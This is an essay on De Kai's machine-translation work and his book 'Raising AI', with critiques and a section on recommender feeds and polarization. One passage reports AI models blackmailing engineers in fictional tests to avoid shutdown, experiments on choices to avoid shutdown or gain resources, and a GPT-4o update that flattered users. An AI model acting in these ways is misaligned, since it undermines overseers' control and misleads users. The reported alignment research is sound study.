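# De Kai's "Raising AI" and the view of AIs as children who learn values from us

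## De Kai's work on machine translation and how it led to his view of AI

De Kai is a professor of computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) who has spent most of his career on machine translation, mainly between Chinese and English. General readers know him for his book *Raising AI* (2025), which argues that AI systems learn their behaviour from the people around them, as children do, and that the public therefore shares responsibility for how the systems turn out. Much of that argument comes from his technical work.

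De Kai signed his research papers Dekai Wu, but professionally he uses only his given name, according to the South China Morning Post. His doctoral research at Berkeley grew out of the Unix Consultant, an early program that answered users in ordinary English. After a postdoctoral post in Toronto, he joined HKUST in 1992 and was among its founding faculty, according to his university profile, *Dekai WU 吳德愷*. He also holds a post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and is an independent director of The Future Society, a think tank on AI ethics, according to Penguin Random House's *De Kai*. In 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, made him one of its first 17 fellows for his "significant contribution to machine translation and inversion transduction grammar", according to the citation quoted by HKUST. In 2019 Google picked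 him for a short-lived ethics council.

### Rules or data

When De Kai was a student in the 1980s, most translation programs ran on rules that linguists wrote by hand: a dictionary, a grammar for each language, and instructions for converting one structure into the other. The alternative was to give a computer a large set of sentences that people had already translated and let it estimate from counts which words and phrases correspond. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed statistical methods in 1949, but it took until the end of the 1980s for a group at IBM to build a serious system on them. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) reported the group's preliminary results for French and English. Most people in the field still worked with rules at the end of the 1990s.

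De Kai favored learning from data. He says that his Berkeley thesis was one of the first to argue for machine learning in language processing. He then chose to work on translation, he said in an interview for Strike Graph's *The AI Creator's Confession* (2025), because Hong Kong in the early 1990s had a small English-speaking elite and a large Chinese-speaking public who could barely understand each other. Hong Kong also had a legislature with transcripts in both languages, the material a statistical translation system needs. By 1996 his group's program had a vocabulary of about 6,500 English and 5,500 Chinese words, most of it learned from those transcripts, and about 86% of its word translations were correct.

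### Inversion transduction grammars

Finding the best translation was harder than learning which words match. Chinese and English put their phrases in different orders, and the IBM method let any Chinese word go to any position in the English sentence. Ten words and ten positions give ten billion arrangements, and the number grows with each extra word. The program had to search these possibilities for the English sentence with the best combined score for how likely it was as English and how likely it was to correspond to the Chinese. This search could take hours for a single sentence.

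De Kai's answer was a formal grammar that generates a sentence in two languages at once, called an inversion transduction grammar (ITG). *Stochastic Inversion Transduction Grammars and Bilingual Parsing of Parallel Corpora* (Wu, 1997) sets it out in full. In its simplest form, an ITG has two kinds of rule for joining phrases. A straight rule puts two neighbouring phrases in the same order in both languages, while an inverted rule reverses their order in one of them. Other rules pair individual words, or allow for a word such as "the" that has no counterpart in the other language.

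One of Wu's examples comes from the Hong Kong transcripts: "The Authority will be accountable to the Financial Secretary." The Chinese, word for word, is "Authority will to Financial Secretary accountable". The parser works on both sentences together, from the bottom up. It joins "Financial" and "Secretary" with a straight rule, then adds "to" with another. Next it joins "be accountable" and "to the Financial Secretary" with an inverted rule, because the Chinese has these phrases in the opposite order, which is the only difference in word order between the two sentences. Two more straight rules attach "will" and "The Authority".

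The grammar is flexible because swaps can sit inside other swaps. If four English phrases appear in the order ABCD, the grammar can produce CDBA by swapping A with B, keeping C and D as they are, and then swapping the two pairs. It can produce 22 of the 24 possible orders this way, all except BDAC and CADB. The grammar has to start by joining two phrases that are neighbours in both languages, and these two orders have no such phrases. In BDAC, for example, A is not next to B, B is not next to C, and C is not next to D.

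With longer sequences the grammar excludes far more, as Wu's counts show:

| Phrases | Orders an ITG can produce | All possible orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 24 | 92% |
| 5 | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| 6 | 394 | 720 | 55% |
| 8 | 8,558 | 40,320 | 21% |
| 10 | 206,098 | 3,628,800 | 6% |

Reusing partial translations reduces the work more than limiting the possible word orders does. Because every phrase is made of two adjacent parts, a program can find the best translations of each stretch of the Chinese sentence once, store them, and combine them to translate longer stretches. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Statistical Machine Translation* (Wu, 1996) does this with a language model that scores each English word by the word before it. Each stored entry must therefore record where the Chinese stretch begins and ends, and the first and last words of its English version. To fill in an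 entry, the program tries every point at which to cut the stretch in two and every pair of English words that could meet at the join. The number of possible values for each of these seven quantities grows at most in proportion to the sentence length n, so the work grows as n^7.

Doubling the length of a sentence then multiplies the work by up to 128, but this growth is polynomial, whereas the work of the unrestricted search grew exponentially. Vieira, Cotterell and Eisner (2021), in *Searching for More Efficient Dynamic Programs*, note that Huang and colleagues reduced the growth from n^7 to n^6 in 2005. The join can happen in two stages. The program first settles which word ends the left half, given the word that starts the right half, and then combines the halves, so it never varies all seven quantities at once.

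In practice, the time per sentence fell from hours to less than a minute on the workstations of the day, though Wu cautioned that the old and new programs differed too much for an exact comparison. Accuracy was about the same. On a sample of short sentences, the new method conveyed the right meaning 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the older search. The English was rough. Where the official transcript had "Our prosperity and stability underpin our way of life", the program produced "Hong Kong's stabilize boom is us life styles's pillar". A newspaper profile by Wang (2012), *Linguist Teaches Machines the Mysteries of Language*, credited the system with 86% to 96% accuracy. The 1996 paper does give a figure of 86%, but for the word list, not for whole sentences.

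This approach assumes that the excluded word orders hardly ever occur in human language. Wu found no real example of them in the Hong Kong data, and limited the claim to languages like English and Chinese, with fairly fixed word order and few inflections. He also wrote that ITGs were still inadequate as full translation models. In *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation*, Bisazza and Federico (2015) agree that the two excluded patterns are rare, but cite a 2006 study with evidence to the contrary. They also report a 2012 experiment in which adding ITG limits did not consistently improve a system that already modeled phrase order well.

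In a 2019 interview for dotmagazine's *Teaching AI to Learn*, De Kai went further and said that the mathematics explains why verbs in all human languages seem to take at most about four core arguments (such as the giver, the gift and the receiver). The table gives this some support, since the grammar allows almost every order of four items but a much smaller share of the orders of eight. But it still allows three quarters of the orders of five, and the counts don't show that four is the maximum.

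### Judging translations by meaning

Around 2010 De Kai turned to measuring translation quality. The usual measure, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a machine's output shares with a human translation. With Chi-kiu Lo, he proposed counting roles in the sentence instead, to check whether a translation preserves "who did what to whom". Their papers on this, listed in the bibliography NLPExplorer, include *Evaluating Machine Translation Utility via Semantic Role Labels*. The resulting measures are HMEANT, in which people label the roles, and MEANT, which automates the labelling.

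Suppose the human translation is "On Monday the minister rejected the union's offer", and a machine produces "On Monday the union rejected the minister's offer". The output uses the same words but reverses who rejected whose offer. A second machine produces "The minister turned down the union's proposal on Monday", which is correct but shares fewer words with the human translation. BLEU scores the first higher. A measure that compares roles gives the first machine credit for the action and the day, but none for who did the rejecting or whose offer it was. It gives the second full credit if it recognises "turned down" and "rejected" as equivalent.

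Starting in the mid-2010s, neural networks displaced the statistical systems for which De Kai had designed his grammar. A neural translator converts the source sentence into arrays of numbers and produces the translation piece by piece. It learns word order along with everything else, and has no stored list of phrase pairs or separate step for rearranging them. De Kai told dotmagazine that ITGs underlie both neural and statistical translation. This claim is hard to accept for the standard neural design, which has no straight or inverted rules. Neural systems did keep the practice of learning from text that people have already translated.

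### Did his translator "spawn" Google Translate?

The Bookseller's *Raising AI* repeats a much larger claim from the publicity for the book, that De Kai built "the world's first global-scale online language translator" and that this "spawned" the translation services of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. Speakers Connect, an agency that represents him, uses the milder phrase "laying the groundwork".

Some evidence supports the claim to be first. HKUST's announcement of his fellowship and Wang's article both date the launch of his web translator, SILC, to 1995. Both were written about sixteen years later, but the 1996 paper confirms that a system of that name was running by then. Online translation itself is older. Gaspari and Hutchins (2007), in *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation*, trace it to 1988, when the translation company SYSTRAN offered a paid service over Minitel,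 the French telephone network's text terminals. SYSTRAN began translating web pages from its own site in 1996, and on 9 December 1997 it launched Babel Fish with the search engine AltaVista. Gaspari and Hutchins call Babel Fish the first free online service and don't mention HKUST in their account of the origins. AltaVista's owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, headlined its press release *Digital Announces First Internet Translation Capability* (1997), but the opening sentence claimed only the first web translation service for European languages, which leaves room for an earlier Chinese one.

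De Kai may well have put the first Chinese–English translator on the web, but "global-scale" is hard to justify for a program with a vocabulary of a few thousand words, drawn from the proceedings of one legislature. His company iSilk later ran a free Chinese–English portal, which Dürst used as an example in a 1999 talk, *The WWW Helps Machine Translation*. The company then gave up the portal to license its technology to other sites, the South China Morning Post reported in *Translation software developer opts for business of licensing of technology*.

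The evidence from Google doesn't support the word "spawned." Franz Och, who led Google's translation work, described its history in *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012). Google began offering translation in 2001 with commercial software. In 2003 some of its engineers set out to improve the service and recruited Och, who had been working on data-driven translation for the American military's research agency. Their system went live in 2006 with Chinese and then Arabic. Och mentions neither HKUST nor ITGs. In the meantime, Google had been using software from SYSTRAN that ran on hand-written rules, and Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) reports that Och's team had replaced it by October 2007. Yahoo's service was Babel Fish under a new owner, so it also came from SYSTRAN's software.

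ITG's influence on research is easier to establish. Other groups used its limits on word order to keep their own searches manageable, and papers that cite Wu's 1996 algorithm include several extensions of the grammar. But HKUST overstated this influence when it called ITG the mathematical basis of most leading translation systems. According to Bisazza and Federico's survey, the standard limit in phrase-based systems, the dominant kind that worked without parse trees, was a cruder cap on how many words the program could skip at a time. De Kai helped make the statistical approach workable for Chinese, but these accounts don't show that Google's product descended from his.

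### Two ideas that he kept

De Kai's later writing on ethics draws on a conviction from these years that people learn language by relating two views of the world. Earlier programs had tried to discover English grammar from English sentences alone. In Wang's article, De Kai compared this to blindfolding a child, tying it to a chair and making it listen to millions of sentences. A child normally hears "ball" while looking at a ball. His program used Chinese text as the second view, in place of sight, and in his view all thinking is translation of this kind. His later proposal that AI should translate between cultures as well as languages follows closely from this idea.

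The comparison has weakened since he first made it. A Chinese transcript is still only text, so his program never saw a ball either. Large language models, which train by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, have become fluent in much the way that was supposed to be impossible for the blindfolded child. De Kai replies that they need absurd quantities of text. He puts a child's total by the age of four at about 15 million words, compared with many trillions for a commercial system. This is a fair point about efficiency, but in making it he gives up the claim that text alone could never be enough.

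The other conviction is that a system of this sort has to learn its behaviour, because programmers can't simply write it in. The HKUST program learned that a given Chinese phrase means "government building" by processing thousands of passages in which the two appeared together. De Kai told dotmagazine that ethics will work the same way. He said that a neural network has few places where an engineer could insert a moral rule, and that AI systems will take their values from the people they observe: "We, all of us, are the training data."

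De Kai's own translation program learned only partly from data. It learned its vocabulary from the legislature's transcripts, but De Kai decided in advance that phrases could only keep their order or swap. No quantity of transcripts could have led the program to produce the order BDAC.

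## The argument that AIs are children and the public are their parents

De Kai was already making this argument in 2019, when he planned to call his book *Artificial Children*. That July, he warned in a dotmagazine interview that machines were learning and spreading culture from the way people dealt with them. He had recently given a TEDx talk in Oakland, "Why AI is impossible without mindfulness". At a summit in Egypt, he spoke about "Artificial Children" and said AI was "nowhere near what a three-year-old can do", Startup Scene ME reported in *How Can We Make AI Conscious*. The old book title also appears on the speaker page for his TEDxSanMigueldeAllende talk, *The biggest fear with AI is fear itself*. He later used that talk's theme for the book's preface.

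The title of *Raising AI*, which MIT Press published in June 2025, emphasizes the adults' job. The publisher's description on Penguin Random House presents AIs as "tweens" who adopted us 10 to 20 years ago, while the headline on a published excerpt calls AI "more toddler than Terminator". Roughly, De Kai thinks AIs have a toddler's understanding and more influence than almost any adult.

### The argument

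He spreads the reasoning over the book, interviews and lectures. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. In the excerpt, De Kai (2025), in *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, writes that AI has moved "from nature to nurture" and learns by copying its "elders and peers".
2. The examples come from the public, in what people write, click, like and share.
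3. The systems influence the public in turn, because they choose what people see and answer their questions.
4. Programmers can't write values in as rules, so the systems will take their values from the examples.
5. Each of us therefore has a parent's duty to set a good example.

In a lecture on the book at Georgetown, De Kai said, "We are the last generation of humans that gets to parent AIs," according to Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*. He expects later generations of AI to learn mainly from other AIs in the labs.

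His practical advice is mostly about online feeds. He advises readers to click more on stories that explain other cultures or take a contrasting perspective, and to like or share respectful, fact-based discussion instead of insults and trolling. According to the summary of his interview on the podcast Team Human, how people behave in front of AIs matters more than what people tell them. He also hopes the metaphor will make people want to improve themselves. In a passage quoted in the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*, he writes that most adults say having children is what makes them want to become better people.

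The argument depends heavily on the claim that we supply the examples AIs learn from. People's behaviour reaches AI systems through their feeds, the ratings they give and the text they write, and one person's influence differs greatly among the three.

### Feeds and the 800 billion AIs

A recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what a user sees, typically uses both a large model shared by all users and a record of what each person has watched, skipped and liked. When someone clicks on a story about another culture, their record changes, and their next recommendations may change too. The company can also use the click to retrain the shared model, but it makes almost no difference there because the training data includes billions of other clicks.

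De Kai's best-known number blurs the distinction between a model and the record attached to it for each user. He told Strike Graph that each of the world's 8 billion people has at least a hundred artificial children, such as a YouTube AI, a Reddit AI and a Netflix AI, which makes 800 billion. About two billion of those people aren't online. The bigger problem is that he counts my YouTube AI and yours separately, although both run on the same model and differ only in the record attached to it.

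The argument works only if one person can raise a child that also shapes society. If each record is a child, a careful user can raise it, but it influences only that user. If the shared model is the child, it influences an enormous number of people, but any one user has only a tiny part in its upbringing.

The reviewer in Mindplex's *We are the training data* (2025) accepted the advice and resolved to stop liking posts on impulse, reasoning that the AIs "will amplify that thing for everyone else". This is partly right, since on many platforms a like can push that post towards other people, especially if few have seen it yet. But that is the ordinary reason to be careful about what one passes on, and it would apply even if the ranking software never learned anything.

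Recommender systems also don't copy their users as a child would. Someone who clicks on insults trains the system to show insults, but the system itself doesn't become rude. De Kai's instruction to "teach your AIs to be polite" makes more sense for a chatbot.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots are a much better example of machines that, in the publisher's words, "want your approval". ChatGPT users can rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores the model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings to the training of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

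The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

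So the public's approval probably did help change how a widely used model behaved, much as De Kai warns. Yet the users hadn't done anything he tells people to avoid. They rewarded answers they liked, and the small group who tried the update before its release seemed to like it too. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the news report *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*. If they had all rated answers equally often, a conscientious user would have given one in every 500 million ratings. Only some users rate answers, so each rater's share is larger than that, but still very small.

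OpenAI had far more control. It chose to add the signal, decided how much weight to give it, and released the update even though some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

### What models learn from text about AI

Text is the largest source of examples of human behaviour for a large language model, which trains on trillions of words. One person's writing is a negligible share of that. Publishers can also try to withhold their texts. The copyright page of *Raising AI* forbids anyone to train AI systems on the book, even though it is about setting them a good example.

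Still, a small share of the text can matter if it deals with the right subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for writing about AI. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the material, including most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

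The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Of these scenarios, 1,503 had no matching invented documents, so they tested whether the lesson carried over.

| Training text | Bad choices where matching documents existed | Bad choices where none existed |
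|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is good evidence for De Kai, because it suggests that what people had already written about AI was making the models worse. The good examples had a larger effect, which lasted through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text.

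The idea of role models explains the effect of the bad examples less well. They had little effect at first, and after the further training, the model that had seen them behaved better than the one that hadn't. The models were also small and answered two-option questions, and each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger systems.

Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. They then trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution,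 Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic trained two open models on documents explaining a set of written principles, and then on conversations that adhered to those principles. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone came close to these reductions.

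This evidence supports the idea that AI systems learn how to behave from what they read, but it gives much less support to the idea that each of us should act as a parent. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 4 billion words. Someone writing a thousand words a day would need 11,000 years to produce them. Adding about a tenth as much at the very end of the initial training worked nearly as well, but even that would take one person about a thousand years to write. The researchers had language models write the documents, and so did Anthropic. De Kai's prediction that AIs will bring up AIs has therefore started to come true, although people in the labs still decide what to teach them.

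The Anthropic results also complicate his emphasis on behaviour over words. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical, and its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

De Kai is right that nobody can simply insert a moral rule into an AI, but that doesn't mean developers have to leave its values to the public. Anthropic wrote down the values it wanted and trained its models towards them, with considerable success.

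### How much like children are they?

De Kai himself points out one large difference, which is that AIs need far more language than children do. He says a commercial model takes the square of a child's 15 million words, which would be 225 trillion. Published training sets are large but smaller than that. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, those come to 11 trillion and 27 trillion words.

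Squaring a number of words doesn't mean much, because the answer depends on the unit. Counting the child's words in thousands before squaring gives 225 billion words instead of 225 trillion. De Kai told Strike Graph that he only wanted to give a sense of the order of magnitude. His underlying point is sound, since Qwen3's training set was nearly two million times the number of words he says a child hears.

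A child also keeps learning from whoever it is with, but a language model mostly doesn't. The host of the Strike Graph interview asked Claude about the episode and read out its reply that every conversation teaches it something about human values. That is misleading, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people talk to it. A conversation can change them only if the company later uses it in training.

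The comparison with a three-year-old is the most dated part of the argument. In the book, as quoted by Mindplex, De Kai calls today's systems "weak AI", capable only of "the three Rs" of regurgitation, routine and remixing. He wants "big and dumb" AI to become "small and smart". In a review for *Science*, quoted in *Giving A.I. Wisdom and Maturity* (Simanaitis, 2025), Adrian Woolfson described this as a contrast between Goliath and David.

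That verdict was already hard to defend a few weeks after the book came out. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold-medal score. The people who set the problems knew the answers, but the models had not seen the problems before and had to work out their own proofs. If building on known mathematics makes those proofs remixing, then nearly all proofs by people are remixing too.

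De Kai did write that the weaknesses of current models would "inevitably" disappear before long, and he told Strike Graph that their "parlor tricks" would change very fast. That forecast has held up much better than his verdict on those models, although the improved models still learned from far more words than a child does.

Imitation also describes how AI learns less completely than it did in 2019. Tice and colleagues note that leading labs now commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, determines the reward. In that part of its training, a system learns from its own successes and failures rather than by copying people.

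### Who the parents are

*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI is better thought of as something to raise than as an enemy, but argues that De Kai is wrong to call the public its parents. Children also copy their siblings, classmates and neighbours, who are not their parents. Parents take responsibility for a child, control its early surroundings and shape its values before it goes out into the world, and users do none of this for an AI system.

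The reviewer assigns the roles differently. Research scientists are something like evolution because they determine which kinds of mind are possible. The engineers who train a model are its early parents, and the companies that deploy it take over later. Users are the neighbourhood, and regulators are the child protection service. On this view, liking varied content protects the user from a bad feed but barely changes the system for anyone else.

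De Kai does propose collective action. He compares technology companies to schools and suggests that readers form the equivalent of parent-teacher associations. Ten months after publication, the reviewer followed the book's link for getting involved and found a subscription page for De Kai's newsletter.

De Kai himself has a better reply than that. In the book's preface, he pairs individual duty with a shared duty to face difficult trade-offs and "co-create meaningful guidelines" for the systems that decide what people see. He also holds companies responsible, and Caitlin Cacciatore's admiring review for Foreword Reviews mentions the book's many examples of technology firms neglecting their parental duties. At Georgetown he said that he would go on working with regulators and companies, but that this "doesn't change the fact that we're the parental role models". He told Strike Graph that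 such decisions shouldn't rest with a handful of people or with anyone who has a conflict of interest. If the labs are the only parents, everyone else has to live with the AIs without any say in how they turn out.

This is a good case for public control over AI, but it rests on people's standing as citizens rather than as parents. People can demand a say in how a company trains its models without having raised them, just as they can vote on schools without having children. De Kai blurred this difference when he told the Georgetown audience "We control the training data" shortly after saying "We are the training data." Everyone contributes to the data, but the people who decide what goes into a training set work for the developers. The GPT-4o episode and the experiments with invented documents both support the LessWrong reviewer on this point.

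Kirkus Reviews also liked the book and called it a "deeply human dive", but noted that it doesn't dwell on the economics of AI companies. That is a serious gap in a book about responsibility, because a company's business model affects whether its software rewards accuracy, time on the site or something else. Kirkus also found the advice on perfecting our AI children so detailed that it recalled Borges's story of a map as large as the territory.

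### Other versions of the metaphor

Calling AIs our children doesn't settle what we owe them. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson uses the image to argue that we should free our artificial descendants to choose what they become. Belshaw's *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence* quotes a more cautious conversation with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The conversation presents caregiving as a potentially powerful metaphor, because each human generation has to give new minds the right kinds of goals in a changing world, but it also stresses that we are nowhere near raising AIs as if they were human.

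Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, published another book called *Raising AI* in 2026. It grew out of watching his own children become harder to control, according to the University of Washington Information School's *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026). In an essay for Rorotoko that November, Shah says he is "borrowing the method, not the sentiment" of parenting and doesn't claim that AI is a child.

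The method is to give a system autonomy in stages, which Shah calls Conformity, Consultation and Collaboration. While the system's abilities are narrow, it follows strict rules. As its abilities broaden, people explain and negotiate, and once it surpasses them in some areas, they work with it as a partner. This avoids much of De Kai's trouble over who the parents are, because the job falls to whoever can widen or narrow a system's freedom, usually its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the governments that regulate them. The method also requires them to judge correctly when a system is ready for more freedom, and they have far less experience of that with AI than parents have with children.

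Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, casts AI as the mother and people as the baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people once they became more intelligent than us. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct. De Kai treats people as the adults because AI is still immature, but Hinton expects that immaturity to be temporary.

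## Recommendation algorithms, partial truths and polarization

De Kai's alarm about badly raised AIs began with social media. Around 2015, he realised that the kind of machine learning he had used to help English and Chinese speakers understand each other was now choosing what people saw online, and he believed it was driving them apart. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment". He is the son of a theoretical physicist and often visited the particle physics laboratory Fermilab while growing up. He told Strike Graph that people can use AI, like nuclear physics, constructively or destructively.

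The comparison with Oppenheimer exaggerates De Kai's part. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, while De Kai worked on translation. His translator and a modern feed are related only in a general way, in that both use records of what people did to estimate what should come next. Still, his argument depends on whether feeds divide people in the way he describes, not on his share of the blame.

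### From clicks to dehumanization

In De Kai's account, feeds rank posts for engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. This favours posts that provoke people or agree with them, so other views drop out of sight. People then fear the groups they no longer hear from. At Georgetown, he said this fear tends to turn into anger and hatred, then demonization, and finally dehumanization.

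In chapter 13 of *Raising AI*, De Kai illustrates the first step with Caolan Robertson, a young British video maker. InfoWars, an American conspiracy-theory outlet, and similar organisations hired Robertson to attract viewers on YouTube. He learned that YouTube's software would promote a controversial video over a more balanced but duller one. One viewer, Caleb, followed such recommendations into the QAnon conspiracy theory, and it took five years and outside help to get him out.

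A ranking system can narrow a feed even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a system handles only two kinds of political post and uses one user's record to estimate the chance of a click on each kind. It then fills all ten places in the next feed with the kind that has the higher estimate. The user clicks on two of every ten posts they see.

| | Attacks on the other party | Explanations of the other party's views |
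|---|---|---|
| Record so far | 6 clicks from 50 views (12%) | 5 clicks from 50 views (10%) |
| After the next feed | 8 clicks from 60 views (13.3%) | 5 clicks from 50 views (10%) |
| After the feed after that | 10 clicks from 70 views (14.3%) | 5 clicks from 50 views (10%) |

The right-hand column never changes because the user no longer sees the explanations and so can't click on them. A one-click difference, which could easily have been luck, was enough to remove them. If the user had ignored all ten attacks in the next feed, the two kinds would have tied at 10%. Real systems score individual posts, predict several reactions at once and try out unfamiliar material, so they rarely exclude a point of view this completely.

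### Neginformation

De Kai thinks leaving things out misleads people more than lying does. In his TEDxKlagenfurt talk, *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy* (2025), he describes a posted video of a dozen people beating and kicking two others. Most viewers would sympathise with the two. The post leaves out the preceding 20 seconds, in which the pair fire guns at an unarmed crowd.

His word for this is neginformation, a partial truth that misleads because it lacks crucial context and that ordinary people spread through negligence. He gets there by adding a fourth category to three that the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan had made standard:

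| | Spread maliciously | Spread without intent to harm |
|---|---|---|
| False | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| True, but missing crucial context | Malinformation | Neginformation |

Someone who crops the video to stir up hatred spreads malinformation, while De Kai's "Uncle Mike", who reshares it without checking what came before, spreads neginformation.

The gap in the older scheme is smaller than he suggests. Chan and Alden's primer for policymakers, *Understanding and Mitigating Disinformation*, defines misinformation as incorrect "or misleading" information that people spread without meaning to deceive. That definition already covers Uncle Mike's case. A separate word may still be useful, because fact-checkers mostly look for false statements and a cropped video contains none.

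De Kai offers no figures for his claim that partial truths far outnumber falsehoods online, but there is good evidence that partial truths can do more damage in total. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Americans' intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt had 46 times the total effect of links that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Some of the most viewed unflagged links were accurate news stories about deaths after vaccination, which gave readers little sense of how rare such deaths were.

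The same study contradicts another of his claims, that a partial truth misleads people more than an outright falsehood. Flagged falsehoods did more harm per view than the accurate stories did, but the accurate stories had a larger total effect because far more people saw them.

Deciding which context is crucial is the harder problem. Every post leaves out almost all context, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will disagree about which omissions matter. De Kai calls omitted context by far the hardest part of the problem.

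### Algorithmic censorship

De Kai also uses "neginformation" for the context that ranking software has hidden from us, which shifts the blame from Uncle Mike to the platform. He calls the software's power to hide context algorithmic censorship. Billions of new items go online every day, and for each one that a feed shows, it leaves out an enormous number that the user never learns about. Chatbots also leave things out when they summarise a subject, and their fluent prose makes the omissions harder to notice.

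De Kai says he uses "censor" descriptively, without moral judgement. But it is a strong word for something that every editor and librarian also does. Users can often still find a low-ranked post by searching or scrolling, an option they don't have when a government bans it.

The questions he draws from the idea are better than its name. He asks people to imagine a search for "climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese". Most want some balance in the results, but struggle to say how much when he asks. Should half the results support what the user already believes, or 80%? When he presses them, their answers vary widely, and many change their minds if the search is for a claim that the Holocaust never happened.

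De Kai concludes that a fixed ratio is the wrong rule. He wants ranking systems to favour items that are verifiable and logically consistent, take account of expert consensus and don't omit crucial context. He also wants companies to publish their ranking criteria. This would be an improvement, and it would also show how much the criteria depend on judgement, since "crucial context" is as hard to define for a machine as for a fact-checker.

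### Why later corrections may not help

De Kai thinks several well-known biases make the damage hard to repair, even if someone who sees the cropped video today sees the full version tomorrow. Anchoring is the tendency to judge new information by what came first. He extends it to the way people frame a subject: once they think of drug policy as a "war on drugs", they ask how to win it and don't ask what sort of enemy could surrender. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In the backfire effect, contrary evidence makes the person believe the original claim more strongly.

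Later experiments have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Its best-known demonstration is *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of them produced the effect. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no such backlash in three more large experiments, and Nyhan has since written that the effect is very rare.

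De Kai still presents hardening one's views when contradicted as an ordinary human reaction, but his argument is stronger without that claim. Anchoring and belief perseverance are enough to explain why a misleading first impression lasts. And if people did harden their views whenever they were contradicted, his own plan to help them understand other groups would make polarization worse.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

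The most direct way to test his account is to change people's feeds and see whether they feel differently about the other side. Researchers usually measure affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the opposing political camp, as distinct from disagreement over policy. They often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

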